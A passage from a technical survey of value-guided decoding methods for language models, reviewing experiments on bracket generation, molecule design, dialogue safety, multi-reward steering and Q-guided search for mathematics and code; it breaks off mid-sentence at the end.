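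One task reuses the three-letter example from the theory section, in which the letter c is forbidden, but here the scorer's errors came from training. Both methods had access to the true reward at the last letter, so neither produced an invalid text, but they could still produce some valid texts too often and others too rarely.

The researchers estimated the KL divergence from the ideal distribution for several text lengths and amounts of training data, repeating each combination 10 times. VGB had a lower divergence than tokenwise guidance, and its advantage grew with length, which agrees with the theory. In the theory section's example with a 10% error, each letter adds about 0.001 to the divergence of tokenwise guidance, or about 0.1 for 100 letters and 1.1 for 1,000. The experiment shows that a scorer's ordinary training errors can also build up.

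The other task makes the scorer's errors larger and more systematic. At many positions, the true value depends on a parity (whether a set of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s). Parities are hard for neural networks to learn by gradient descent. At other positions, the text reveals the latest parity, so the scorer can easily detect a mistake after it happens. This resembles the theory section's example of scores that arrive one token late.

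VGB took less computing time than tokenwise guidance to find a text with a reward of 1, and the gap widened as the texts got longer. To see why, suppose a text contains 10 independent choices, each with a 50% chance of being right, and the scorer detects each wrong choice immediately. Restarting the whole text after every failure would take 1,024 attempts at the text on average. Deleting only the latest wrong choice and trying it again would take about two attempts per choice, or 20 in total.

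### Balanced brackets

For the bracket task, Rohatgi and colleagues used a trained transformer as the base model. The model writes strings of 32 round and square brackets, and the brackets must close in the correct order. In the training data, 80% of the brackets were square. The model was almost perfect at completing strings like those in its training data, but much less accurate when the beginning it was given contained many round brackets.

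The researchers chose a prefix of 16 round brackets and trained a scorer on 10,000 of the base model's completions. They measured accuracy and diversity (the number of different correct completions). They compared VGB with two methods that generate several candidate blocks at a time. Block best-of-N keeps the candidate with the highest value, as in blockwise guidance. Block rejection sampling accepts each candidate with a probability that depends on its value, and becomes tokenwise guidance when each block is one token long.

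Across blocks of 1 to 16 tokens and up to 32 candidates per block, no setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. With 32 candidates, both methods queried the base model about as often as VGB did, so VGB's result did not depend on making more queries. Measuring diversity matters because a method could otherwise get a perfect score by writing the same correct string every time.

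Another test used 12 unusual beginnings and approximated the distance from the ideal distribution, because estimating the exact distance would have taken too much computation. After the first few rounds of scorer training, VGB came closer to the ideal distribution than tokenwise guidance did. It also needed fewer queries than drawing complete strings from the base model and rejecting the invalid ones.

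### Python tests and a forbidden letter

Rohatgi and colleagues also tried VGB on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a pre-trained language model with half a billion parameters. The prompt contained a randomly named Python function that appends an item to a list, and the model had to write a valid test case for it. A program can check whether a test case is valid, but valid test cases vary in length and in the types of object they contain. The ideal output has the same mix of valid test cases as the base model's output.

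Rohatgi and colleagues collected 1,000 valid test cases from each method and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for tokenwise guidance. The gap is about twice its own standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. They suspect that some lengths are harder to generate than others, which biases tokenwise guidance towards the easier ones. The methods' errors in the distribution of object types were too close to distinguish. The share of distinct test cases was also nearly the same, at 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for tokenwise guidance.

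Their last task needs no trained scorer. Qwen-2.5-0.5B has to write a 32-token English sentence without the letter "e". The value estimate is 0 for a prefix that contains an "e" and $\alpha^k$ otherwise, where $k$ is the number of tokens left to write. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is a rough guess at the chance that the next token will contain no "e".

All allowed next tokens have the same estimate, so tokenwise guidance simply removes the tokens that contain an "e" and rescales the other probabilities. After "Many of", for example, it can't choose "the" or "these" and may have to continue with an unlikely word. VGB can go back and delete "of". If $q$ is the base model's probability that the next token is allowed, then the probability that VGB's next move is a deletion works out as

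$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + q}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 36% when $q$ is 0.9 and 83% when $q$ is 0.1, so even this crude estimate makes VGB back out of prefixes that leave few natural continuations. Over a wide range of $\alpha$, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from tokenwise guidance, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that these improvements mostly required more computation. The experiments also measured how closely each method matched an ideal distribution, but a bias towards certain lengths may not matter to a user who needs only one valid test case.

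### Making replies longer

Length is another reward that a program can measure exactly. Mudgal and colleagues used it to compare guidance with fine-tuning on replies to Reddit conversations, where the ideal distribution is too large to compute. The reward was the logarithm of the reply's length divided by 1,024 tokens, so doubling the length always added 0.69 to the reward. Both the base model and the value scorer were versions of PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. The researchers varied the strength of each method and compared the average length at the same KL divergence from the base model.

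With either the CD-FUDGE or the CD-Q scorer, tokenwise guidance achieved a better trade-off than fine-tuning with PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), DPO, or IPO (a DPO variant with different regularization). Measuring divergence over whole replies should have favoured the fine-tuning methods, so their lower scores must come from imperfect training, not from the objective.

Best-of-K and blockwise guidance with a CD-Q scorer did best. With six candidates per block, blockwise guidance gave nearly the same length and KL divergence as choosing the longest of 50 complete replies, but generated about an eighth as many tokens for each token it kept. By the bound in the section on learning and applying values, best-of-50 has a divergence of at most 2.93 and choosing among six candidates adds at most 0.96 per block, so about three blocks have the same bound as best-of-50.

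Blockwise guidance with a CD-FUDGE scorer did much worse, although the reward was exact. Mudgal and colleagues suspect the scorer's noisy length predictions caused this. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates often selects a candidate whose value the scorer has overestimated. The training method therefore mattered more for blockwise guidance than for tokenwise guidance, where both scorers did well.

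Because blockwise guidance generates extra candidates, Mudgal and colleagues also let the DPO model write 4, 8 or 16 replies and kept the longest. Blockwise guidance with the same number of candidates still had the better trade-off, and its advantage grew as that number increased.

### Designing molecules

*Q-Steer* (Wang, Bi and Song, 2026) applies guidance to models that write molecules as strings of characters. A program scores each finished molecule, for example on its similarity to a known drug. The benchmark has 23 such tasks and allows each run to score up to 10,000 molecules. An optimization algorithm updates the generator's weights during the run, so the base model is not fixed. The experiment therefore tests whether guidance helps a model that is also learning from the molecules it writes.

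The value scorer is a small recurrent network trained with squared error to predict a molecule's final score from each prefix and next token. At each step, the software takes the predicted values for the valid tokens, subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the values by 0.5, limits them to between −5 and 5, and adds them to the logits.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes beta vary from prefix to prefix. If the values at a prefix have a standard deviation of 0.5, the guidance strength is 1, but if their standard deviation is 0.01, it is 50. Small and possibly meaningless differences therefore have as much influence as large ones. The theorem for soft Q-values doesn't cover this rule, which Wang and colleagues present as a practical approximation.

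The experiments used two generators, a recurrent network and a GPT-2-style transformer, each with four optimization algorithms. In all eight combinations, guidance raised the mean score of the valid, distinct molecules by 0.033 to 0.049, and the mean rose on 18 to 20 of the 23 tasks. The average score of the top ten molecules improved less reliably, rising on 7 to 10 tasks with the recurrent generator and on 12 to 16 with the transformer.

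The comparison gives guidance one advantage, because the scorer learned from molecules that had already been scored for the same task and did not count towards the 10,000. Wang and colleagues state that they matched only the number of molecules scored during the run, not the total computation. An unguided generator given the same extra data might also have improved.

Two control experiments give stronger evidence that the token values themselves were useful. Wang and colleagues ran them with the recurrent generator and PPO.

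| Values added to the logits | Change in mean score | Tasks improved, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's own value | +0.034 | 19 |
| The same value for every token | +0.002 | 12 |
| The same values, assigned to the wrong tokens | −0.046 | 3 |

Adding the same value to every token's logit does not steer the model, so the +0.002 is probably random variation between runs. Assigning the values to the wrong tokens lowered the score, even though the values kept their sizes, so the gain did not come from merely disturbing the logits or making the generator's output less random.

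Guidance also reduced the share of distinct molecules in all eight combinations, by 21 percentage points with the recurrent generator and PPO but by less than 2 points in most of the others. In a shorter test on six tasks, Wang and colleagues varied the multiplier, which they normally set to 0.5. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the gain in mean score from 0.059 to 0.101, but the drop in the share of distinct molecules grew from 12 to 20 points. Doubling it again to 1 added almost nothing to the score and lowered the share of distinct molecules by another point.

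## Experiments on dialogue, summaries and safety

No program can compute how helpful or harmless a reply is, so experiments on these qualities rely on learned reward models, which can be wrong.

### How the studies measure success

The simplest measure is the reward model's average score for the steered replies. It is a weak test because the value scorer was trained to predict those scores. If the reward model overrates long replies, steering with an accurate scorer will make replies longer and raise the average, even if readers don't prefer the longer replies. Many studies therefore also report a win rate, the share of prompts for which a separate judge prefers the steered reply to the base model's. The judge is usually another language model, which may have the same bias.

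Both measures should be read alongside the KL divergence, because a method can often get more reward by moving further from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues focus on divergences below 10, because policies above that show clear signs of overfitting. They measure the divergence of tokenwise guidance and the fine-tuned models, but use upper bounds for best-of-K and blockwise guidance. The true divergences of the latter two may be lower, so the plots may understate how well they perform.

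Different judges can also measure different things when scoring the same qualities. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* scores the same replies for helpfulness and harmlessness with both GPT-4o-mini and two specialized reward models. Across all methods and settings, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness scores was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the specialized models. GPT-4o-mini's two scores apparently both reflected a single overall rating of each reply. A method that trades helpfulness for safety can therefore appear effective when scored by the specialized models and almost useless when scored by GPT-4o-mini.

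### Controlled Decoding on dialogue and summaries

For dialogue, Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. They used it to train CD-FUDGE and CD-Q scorers on Reddit conversations, then used PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model, to judge the results. Tokenwise guidance with either scorer did little better than the fine-tuning baselines, although it had clearly beaten them when the reward was response length. Blockwise guidance won far more comparisons at the same divergence but did not match best-of-K.

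The scorers' low accuracy may explain this. Mudgal and colleagues tested each network on 1,500 pairs of complete replies. The reward model preferred the same reply as the human annotator in 71% of pairs, while both scorers did so in 63%. Guessing would give 50%. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. The change from Reddit conversations to Anthropic's pairs may also have reduced the scorers' accuracy. During decoding, the scorers must judge unfinished replies, which is harder.

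Best-of-K avoids this loss of accuracy because it ranks finished replies with the reward model. Blockwise guidance uses the weaker scorer, but it compares blocks, which differ more than single tokens do. If each token contributed independently to the reward, the typical difference between two 32-token blocks would be about 5.7 times the difference between two tokens, so the same scoring error would reverse fewer rankings.

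Mudgal and colleagues also found that shorter blocks gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence. This may be partly because cutting the blocks from 32 tokens to 8 makes the bound on divergence about four times as large, while the true divergence may grow more slowly. They didn't try blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the efficiency gain over best-of-K would disappear.

On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise guidance with CD-Q beat fine-tuning with IPO but again did worse than best-of-K. This comparison did not include tokenwise guidance.

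The success of blockwise guidance shows that learned values can rank continuations. But this method adds nothing to the logits, so its success is not evidence for adding Q-values to them. Only tokenwise guidance tests that approach in these experiments, and its results on dialogue were weak.

The scorer also did not make blockwise guidance better than best-of-K when both generated the same number of tokens. With the same number of candidates, the two methods generate equally many tokens for each token they keep. Mudgal and colleagues gave each method four candidates from a DPO-trained model, and the two performed equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness.

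Han and colleagues report better results for the addition rule in *Value Augmented Sampling*. Their tokenwise method outperformed PPO and DPO on standard benchmarks and came close to best-of-128 with less compute at inference. Like Mudgal and colleagues, they add the expected reward-to-go, so the weak result on dialogue does not reflect a general limit of that rule. Han and colleagues may have learned better values by training with TD(λ), but they also used different models.

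### Combining several rewards

Like Han and colleagues, Mudgal and colleagues combined separate scorers while generating text. Guidance towards helpful and harmless replies had also made the replies longer, so they subtracted a length score during blockwise guidance. This kept the length near the base model's but lowered the win rate. Some of the original gain had therefore depended on longer replies, either because they contained more useful material or because the judge favoured length.

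Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, apply the idea to tokenwise guidance. They train one small scorer per quality, multiply each scorer's output by a weight that the user chooses, and add the sum to the logits of the 15 tokens that the base model ranks highest. Their training starts from the base model's completions and then alternates between guiding the base model and retraining the scorer on the guided text. The target for a prefix is the average, over several completions, of

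$$\text{reward}(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current guided policy. The second term is the KL penalty that Evolutionary Guided Decoding leaves out of its targets. Carleton and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind never lower the values, and that the policy becomes optimal if the values converge to the optimal ones. The practical version departs from the proof by changing beta between rounds, tuning the guidance strength separately and rescaling the candidates' values.

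Adding soft Q-values for different rewards is also only an approximation, and the error can be large. Suppose that after token A, half the completions are helpful but harmful and half are harmless but unhelpful, with a reward of 1 for each good quality present and 0 otherwise. After token B, every completion scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights, every completion of either token has a combined reward of 0.5, so guidance should leave the relative probability of A and B unchanged. At beta = 0.1, however, A has a soft Q-value of 0.93 for each quality, against 0.5 for B, so the weighted sum makes A about 74 times as likely relative to B as it was under the base model. The error arises because each soft Q-value is calculated as if later guidance will favor that quality alone, while no completion after A has both.

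Carleton and colleagues tested the method on a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model, using 100 held-out prompts per dataset and three replies to each prompt. The table compares the method with PPO when each optimizes one quality at a time.

| Quality | Reward, MAVIS | Reward, PPO | KL divergence, MAVIS | KL divergence, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.11 | 2.10 | 33.17 | 17.81 |
| Harmlessness | 2.43 | 2.46 | 6.26 | 4.23 |
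| Humour | 2.36 | 2.36 | 9.55 | 10.43 |
| Summary quality | 1.61 | 1.59 | 7.79 | 7.91 |
| Faithfulness of summaries | −0.52 | −0.54 | 3.90 | 3.93 |

The rewards are almost equal, partly because Carleton and colleagues kept training each scorer until it beat PPO on both reward and divergence or stopped improving. The divergences are more informative, since MAVIS needed nearly twice PPO's divergence to reach the same helpfulness and about 1.5 times PPO's for slightly less harmlessness. Best-of-K would need about $7 \times 10^{14}$ replies before the bound on its divergence reached 33. Tokenwise guidance can thus move much further from the base model than best-of-K can, but a reward model's scores may no longer be reliable at that distance. The scores in the table come from the same reward models used to train the scorers.

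Carleton and colleagues compared the trade-offs each method could reach between pairs of qualities as the weighting of those qualities varied. On dialogue, MAVIS matched or exceeded models they had trained with PPO for each weighting. On both datasets, it outperformed two less compute-intensive approaches that fine-tune one model per quality and then average the models' weights or predictions. When MAVIS used its values to search among N candidates, it also outperformed the weight-averaged model choosing the best of N replies in almost all cases. That comparison matches the number of candidates but not the total computation, since MAVIS also runs its scorers.

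Users still have to choose the weights, but LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derives one from a safety limit. It guides the text using the score from a reward model minus a penalty weight times the score from a separate harm model. LARA samples base-model replies to a small set of prompts and uses them to estimate the average harm under the tilted distribution for different weights. This average never rises as the weight increases, so a binary search can find the smallest weight that meets the limit. For Llama-3.2-3B, the weight was 0.6.

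This guarantee applies to the distribution over complete replies, and tokenwise methods only approximate it. On 1,024 prompts scored by specialized reward models, best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q made replies less harmful but also less helpful than the unsteered model's. GPT-4o-mini rated CD-Q much better than the reward models did, but still rated best-of-N higher. The researchers wrote their own version of CD-Q because the original code was unavailable, so their implementation may explain some of its weakness.

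### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

All these tokenwise methods apply guidance at every step. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* proposes doing so only when the base model is uncertain about the next token. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\log \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens are equally likely. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the software adds the scorer's values to the logits of the ten most likely tokens. Otherwise it samples from the base model as usual. A threshold of about 1, roughly the entropy of a choice between three equally likely tokens, worked best across the models and tasks.

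The researchers steered models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on harmful requests and general instructions. Guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results. The table gives GPT-4o's average ratings, from 1 to 10, on 100 prompts per test. The last column shows ratings for the developers' own instruction-tuned models.

| Model and test | Unsteered | All tokens guided | Uncertain tokens guided | Instruction-tuned |
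|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

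Most differences between guiding all tokens and guiding only the uncertain ones are small. The clearest difference is for Qwen3-4B on general instructions, where guiding every token barely helped. The main judge, a reward model, also rated guiding only the uncertain tokens higher on general instructions for both Qwen models. That judge belongs to the same series as the reward model used to train the scorers, so GPT-4o is the more independent judge.

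Llama-3.2-3B remained well below its instruction-tuned version. The researchers attribute this to the base model, which often repeated itself or copied the prompt. Choosing among its ten most likely tokens may not be enough to produce a good answer.

The researchers found that scorers trained like CD-FUDGE, an earlier method, gave nearly the same value to every prefix after the first few tokens. They therefore required only that the average of the scorer's values over a response match the response's reward. Guiding every token with these values raised Qwen3-1.7B's reward-model score from 12.99 to 16.25 on harmful requests and from 3.13 to 5.53 on general instructions.

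Minimizing their loss no longer guarantees that a scorer predicts the expected reward-to-go. A scorer could fit the loss perfectly by returning zero for every unfinished prefix and 50 times the reward for a finished 50-token response, which would give no guidance until the last token. The trained scorers did respond to earlier tokens. When the researchers inserted a nonsense phrase a quarter of the way through a response, the values at the phrase were 3 to 5 standard deviations below those elsewhere. But the values rose again after the phrase, whereas an accurate forecast should stay low because the model can't delete it. This suggests that the scorer rates the quality of the latest words as well as, or instead of, forecasting the final reward. Such ratings can still help choose a token, but they are not Q-values as the theory defines them.

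The researchers chose comparison methods that needed no more computation than guiding every token. Guiding about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 in most settings, and guiding 20–40% matched a blockwise search with 16-token blocks and eight candidates. This is better evidence for the addition rule than Mudgal and colleagues' dialogue results, because here tokenwise guidance matched methods that select among candidates.

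They report a fourfold saving, counting two scorer passes per token at the 20% setting against eight base-model passes for best-of-8. Guidance also needs one base-model pass per token, which brings its total to three and reduces the saving to about 2.7-fold. Neither figure includes the scoring of the eight finished replies, which can run in parallel. Their version of best-of-8 ranked replies with the value scorer instead of the reward model, and sampled from the 40 most likely tokens instead of ten. Both choices may have weakened it.

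Sparse guidance can also be combined with best-of-N selection, which then needs fewer candidates because each one is better. For the same quality, the combination reduced sampling time by a factor of 5.5 on Qwen3-1.7B, 9.4 on Qwen3-4B and 18.9 on Llama-3.2-3B when prompts were run one at a time. It used about twice as much memory because the scorer was as large as the base model.

### Removing tokens below a safety threshold

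Guidance can also degrade replies that would have been safe without it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) limits this damage by using a cut-off instead of adding values to the logits. A scorer estimates the probability that the base model's completion will be safe. The method samples a token from the base model and accepts it if the estimate for the extended prefix is at least $c$. Otherwise it samples again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If every attempt fails, it uses the candidate with the highest estimate.

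Tokens that pass the cut-off keep their relative base probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule treats tokens with values of 0.6 and 0.95 the same. It amounts to adding zero to the logits of acceptable tokens and minus infinity to the rest, so its success doesn't show that the size of a Q-value carries useful information.

The cut-off makes it possible to bound needless interventions. If the values are exact and the base model's reply to a prompt is safe with probability $p$, then

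$$P(\text{value ever falls below } c \mid \text{reply is safe}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

When $p$ is 0.9, a cut-off of 0.2 disturbs at most 2.8% of safe replies, and a cut-off of 0.5 disturbs at most 11%. For a mix of prompts, the theorem uses the average of the last factor over safe replies.

The proof uses the odds of harm, $(1-V)/V$, after each token the base model writes. Among replies that turn out safe, these odds don't rise on average from one token to the next. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches $k$ times its starting value is at most $1/k$. In the example, the odds start at 1/9 and must reach 4, a 36-fold increase, for $V$ to cross the cut-off of 0.2. The chance that a safe reply ever crosses it is therefore at most 1/36, however long the reply is.

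Learned values can violate the bound, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the cut-off using a separate set of safe base-model replies. They set it to disturb no more than a chosen share of safe replies on average. In their experiments, the share disturbed stayed close to this target.

They also compare how errors in the learned values affect the two rules. If every learned value is within 0.1 of the truth and beta is 0.1, the addition rule's next-token distribution can differ from the correct one by a total variation distance of up to 0.46. With the same error bound, the filter makes no mistakes if every candidate's true value is more than 0.1 from the cut-off. It can do worse than the addition rule when many candidates are close to the cut-off, because a small error can then remove a good token or admit a bad one.

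Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 500 prompts from each of two safety datasets. Their scorer was a three-layer network that reads the base model's hidden state. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness better than ARGS, Controlled Decoding and a rejection-sampling method, while using a similar amount of computation. Its replies were also closer in meaning to the base model's. The advantage came from safe replies, which the other methods often made less helpful. On unsafe replies, the filter performed about as well as the other methods.

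The same Llama 3.1 model supplied the safety labels for training and judged the final replies. The scorer may have learned that model's mistakes, in which case the safety scores would be too high.

### Why guiding a few tokens can be enough

The theory gives the cost of leaving some tokens unguided. Suppose the soft Q-values are exact, and a sparse policy $\pi$ uses them at some prefixes and the base model's own probabilities at the others. Splitting the earlier identity for $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$ by token gives

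$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{\text{unguided } s}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Leaving a token unguided loses little reward wherever the best policy would barely change the base model's probabilities. This can happen because the plausible tokens lead to similar rewards, as when two synonyms fit the sentence, or because the base model already gives the right token a high probability. Sparse guidance can match dense guidance in either case, so a match is not in itself evidence that the base model's logits contain the reward.

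With exact values, guiding fewer tokens could never improve the KL-regularized objective. The judges rated quality without penalizing divergence from the base model, so their ratings don't test this directly. But scorer errors are a plausible reason why dense guidance sometimes did worse. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. If the scorer overrates the second token by 5 points, a guidance strength of 1 raises its probability to 60%. The average scores in the sparse-steering experiments ranged from about −23 to 18, so an error of 5 is not extreme. Leaving tokens unguided where the base model is confident protects those choices from such errors. The choice of tokens matters, since guiding the same share of tokens at random worked less well.

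Entropy is only a rough guide to where Q-values matter. In the star graph, the reward depends entirely on the first node. If the base model gives every branch equal probability, the entropy there is 1.61 with five branches, 1.10 with three and 0.69 with two. A threshold of 1 would trigger guidance there in the two larger graphs but not in the smallest. If the base model confidently chose the wrong branch, the entropy would be near zero and sparse guidance would not correct the mistake.

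## Experiments on mathematics and code with Q-guided search

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, so these tasks avoid the doubts about learned judges. Researchers have either added Q-values to the base model's logits, which changes the probability of every next token, or used them to rank partial solutions in a search, which leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. The experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all the base models, so the accuracies are useful for comparing methods but don't indicate what current systems can do.

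### Adding soft Q-values to the logits

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on the full GSM8K test set and on 500 MATH problems, using a one-billion-parameter scorer and beta set to 0.1. They compared it with Controlled Decoding (CD), which adds the expected reward-to-go instead of the soft Q-value. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one sampled answer per problem.

| Test and base model | Unguided | CD | Q♯ | KL divergence, CD | KL divergence, Q♯ |
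|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

On GSM8K, CD achieved most of the accuracy gain that Q♯ did, so the choice between the two Q-values had little effect on accuracy. The divergence with Q♯ was less than half that with CD in all four comparisons.

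Zhou and colleagues also varied the guidance strength on GSM8K validation problems. Q♯ had a better trade-off between accuracy and divergence than CD. As the strength increased, CD's divergence rose steeply and its accuracy fell below the unguided model's. As the theory predicts, stronger guidance makes CD exaggerate small differences between tokens, so a wrong ranking does far more damage than under the soft rule. If two tokens have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, CD favours the first by a factor of 2.7 when beta is 0.1 and 22,000 when beta is 0.01, while the soft rule never favours it by more than a factor of 1.14.

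In one of the researchers' examples of successful guidance, a woman eats two cookies a night and wants to know how many dozen she needs for 30 days. The unguided model correctly found that she needs 60 cookies, then guessed seven dozen because 84 is more than 60. The guided model divided 60 by 12 and answered five.

The learned values were still far from exact. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, exact soft guidance at beta = 0.1 would raise that to 99.6%, with a divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6. On MATH, the guided Llama 3.1 8B failed more than half the problems at an average divergence of 8.69. The sampling settings may explain part of that divergence, but much of it probably came from scorer errors.

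Hard problems also provide little training data. Zhou and colleagues discarded questions whose 16 sampled answers were all wrong, which would happen 85% of the time for a problem with a 1% success rate. Their theoretical bound on the learned policy's shortfall also grows as the base model succeeds less often.

A small scorer can help a much larger model. Llama 3.1 70B improved on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1% with a one-billion-parameter scorer and to 64.1% with a three-billion-parameter scorer. The older Llama 3 70B gained only about one point, from 45.6% to 46.4% with the smaller scorer and 46.7% with the larger one.

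### Guidance compared with more samples

A simpler way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and choose the most common one. Zhou and colleagues tried this with eight answers. They also rated the finished answers with the Q♯ scorer, then either chose the one with the highest value or weighted each answer's vote by its value.

| How the final answer is chosen | GSM8K, unguided | GSM8K, guided | MATH, unguided | MATH, guided |
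|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 69.1 | 78.4 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| Majority vote over eight | 85.8 | 88.1 | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| Highest-valued of eight | 85.9 | 86.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Weighted vote over eight | 88.5 | 89.2 | 59.2 | 60.6 |

The GSM8K columns are for Llama 3 8B and the MATH columns are for Llama 3.1 8B. Voting over eight unguided answers improved MATH accuracy by 13.1 points, compared with 2.8 points for guiding a single answer. Guiding all eight answers added another 3.1 points to the vote. Together, voting and guidance brought the 8B model close to the unguided 70B model's single-sample accuracy of 60.6%.

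Voting over eight answers requires the base model to generate eight times as much text. Guidance adds one scorer pass per token, covering 20 candidate tokens. The arithmetic in a pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so for each token of the answer, a one-billion-parameter scorer does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an 8B base model. A guided answer therefore takes about 3.5 times as much arithmetic as an unguided one with an 8B base model, and about 1.3 times as much with a 70B base model.

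On a lightly loaded server, running time can increase much less than the amount of arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues didn't report votes over three or four answers, so their results don't show which method is better for the same amount of arithmetic. Majority voting also requires a program to tell which answers match, which is difficult for written proofs. Choosing the highest-valued answer doesn't require matching.

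On MATH, using the same scorer to choose among eight unguided answers worked better (54.0%) than using it to steer a single answer (46.7%). Guiding the eight candidates as well made no difference. The scorer's values evidently contained information that adding them to the logits did not fully use.

### Choosing which partial solution to extend

Search uses a scorer's rankings before the answers are complete. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Q\**, treat a whole reasoning step as one action. A step is a line of text in mathematics and 24 tokens in code. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The scorer's target is the optimal Q-value of ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no KL penalty:

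$$Q^*(s,a) = \text{reward}(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(sa,a')$$

Here $s$ is the partial solution, $a$ is the next step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. With no discounting, the exact value is 1 whenever a correct answer is still possible, which is true of almost every partial solution because the next line could correct an earlier mistake. The labels are useful only because they come from limited attempts to finish the solution.

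The researchers propose three ways to estimate the labels:

- **Bootstrapping:** take the highest value that the previous version of the scorer gives to any of the base model's top candidates for the following step.
- **Rollouts:** let the base model finish the solution repeatedly and take the best reward.
- **A stronger model:** let a model such as GPT-4 finish the solution and use its reward.

They found rollouts to be the most effective and reliable. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the best of $n$ independent rollouts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With ten rollouts, this probability is 40% when $p$ is 0.05 and 99.9% when $p$ is 0.5. The labels can therefore separate hopeless partial solutions from promising ones, but barely distinguish a 50% chance of success from a 90% chance.

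The search then uses A\*, a 1968 algorithm originally designed to find shortest paths. Each partial solution has the score

$$f(s) = g(s) + \lambda \max_a Q(s,a)$$

The first term rates the steps already written, the second estimates the best result still achievable, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The procedure is:

1. Put the question on a list of partial solutions.
2. Remove the partial solution with the highest score from the list.
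3. If it is complete, return it. Otherwise, ask the base model for six possible next steps and add the six longer solutions to the list.
4. Return to step 2.

Suppose the list contains partial solutions with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The search extends the first, but if the best extension scores only 0.5, it switches to the second. So it can abandon a bad line of reasoning, as VGB does by deleting tokens. Unlike VGB, it is designed to find the highest score rather than to sample from the tilted distribution.

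A\* is guaranteed to find the best path only if it never underestimates what is still achievable, which a learned scorer can't ensure. The researchers collected six complete solutions per question and chose the one with the highest score. The table compares this method with using the same scorer only to choose among complete answers.

| Test and base model | Unguided | Best-of-N | Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|
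| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B fine-tuned for mathematics | 65.2 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| MATH, Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on synthetic problems | 41.9 | 46.8 | 49.1 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 50.8 | 54.3 | 55.4 |
| MBPP (short Python programs), CodeQwen1.5 7B | 74.6 | 75.0 | 77.0 |

On GSM8K, adding a second model's ratings of the steps already written raised accuracy to 80.8%. Fine-tuning the base model with PPO on the Q-value scorer reached only 67.6%. The MBPP search also penalized code with errors such as mismatched brackets, so the gain on MBPP isn't due to the Q-values alone.

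Wang, Deng and colleagues don't compare Q\* with majority voting or equalize total computation across methods. Sampling six candidates for every step can require generating much more text than writing six complete answers. The results show that the scorer can usefully rank unfinished solutions, but they don't establish that search is the best use of the extra computation.

### Looking ahead before each token

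Search can also operate on single tokens. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) reuse the value network that PPO trains alongside a language model, which developers usually discard after training. The network estimates the future reward, minus the KL penalty, when that language model finishes the text. They combine it with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations before choosing each token. Their tasks concern text preferences, not mathematics or code.

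Each simulation starts at the current prefix and follows the token that maximizes

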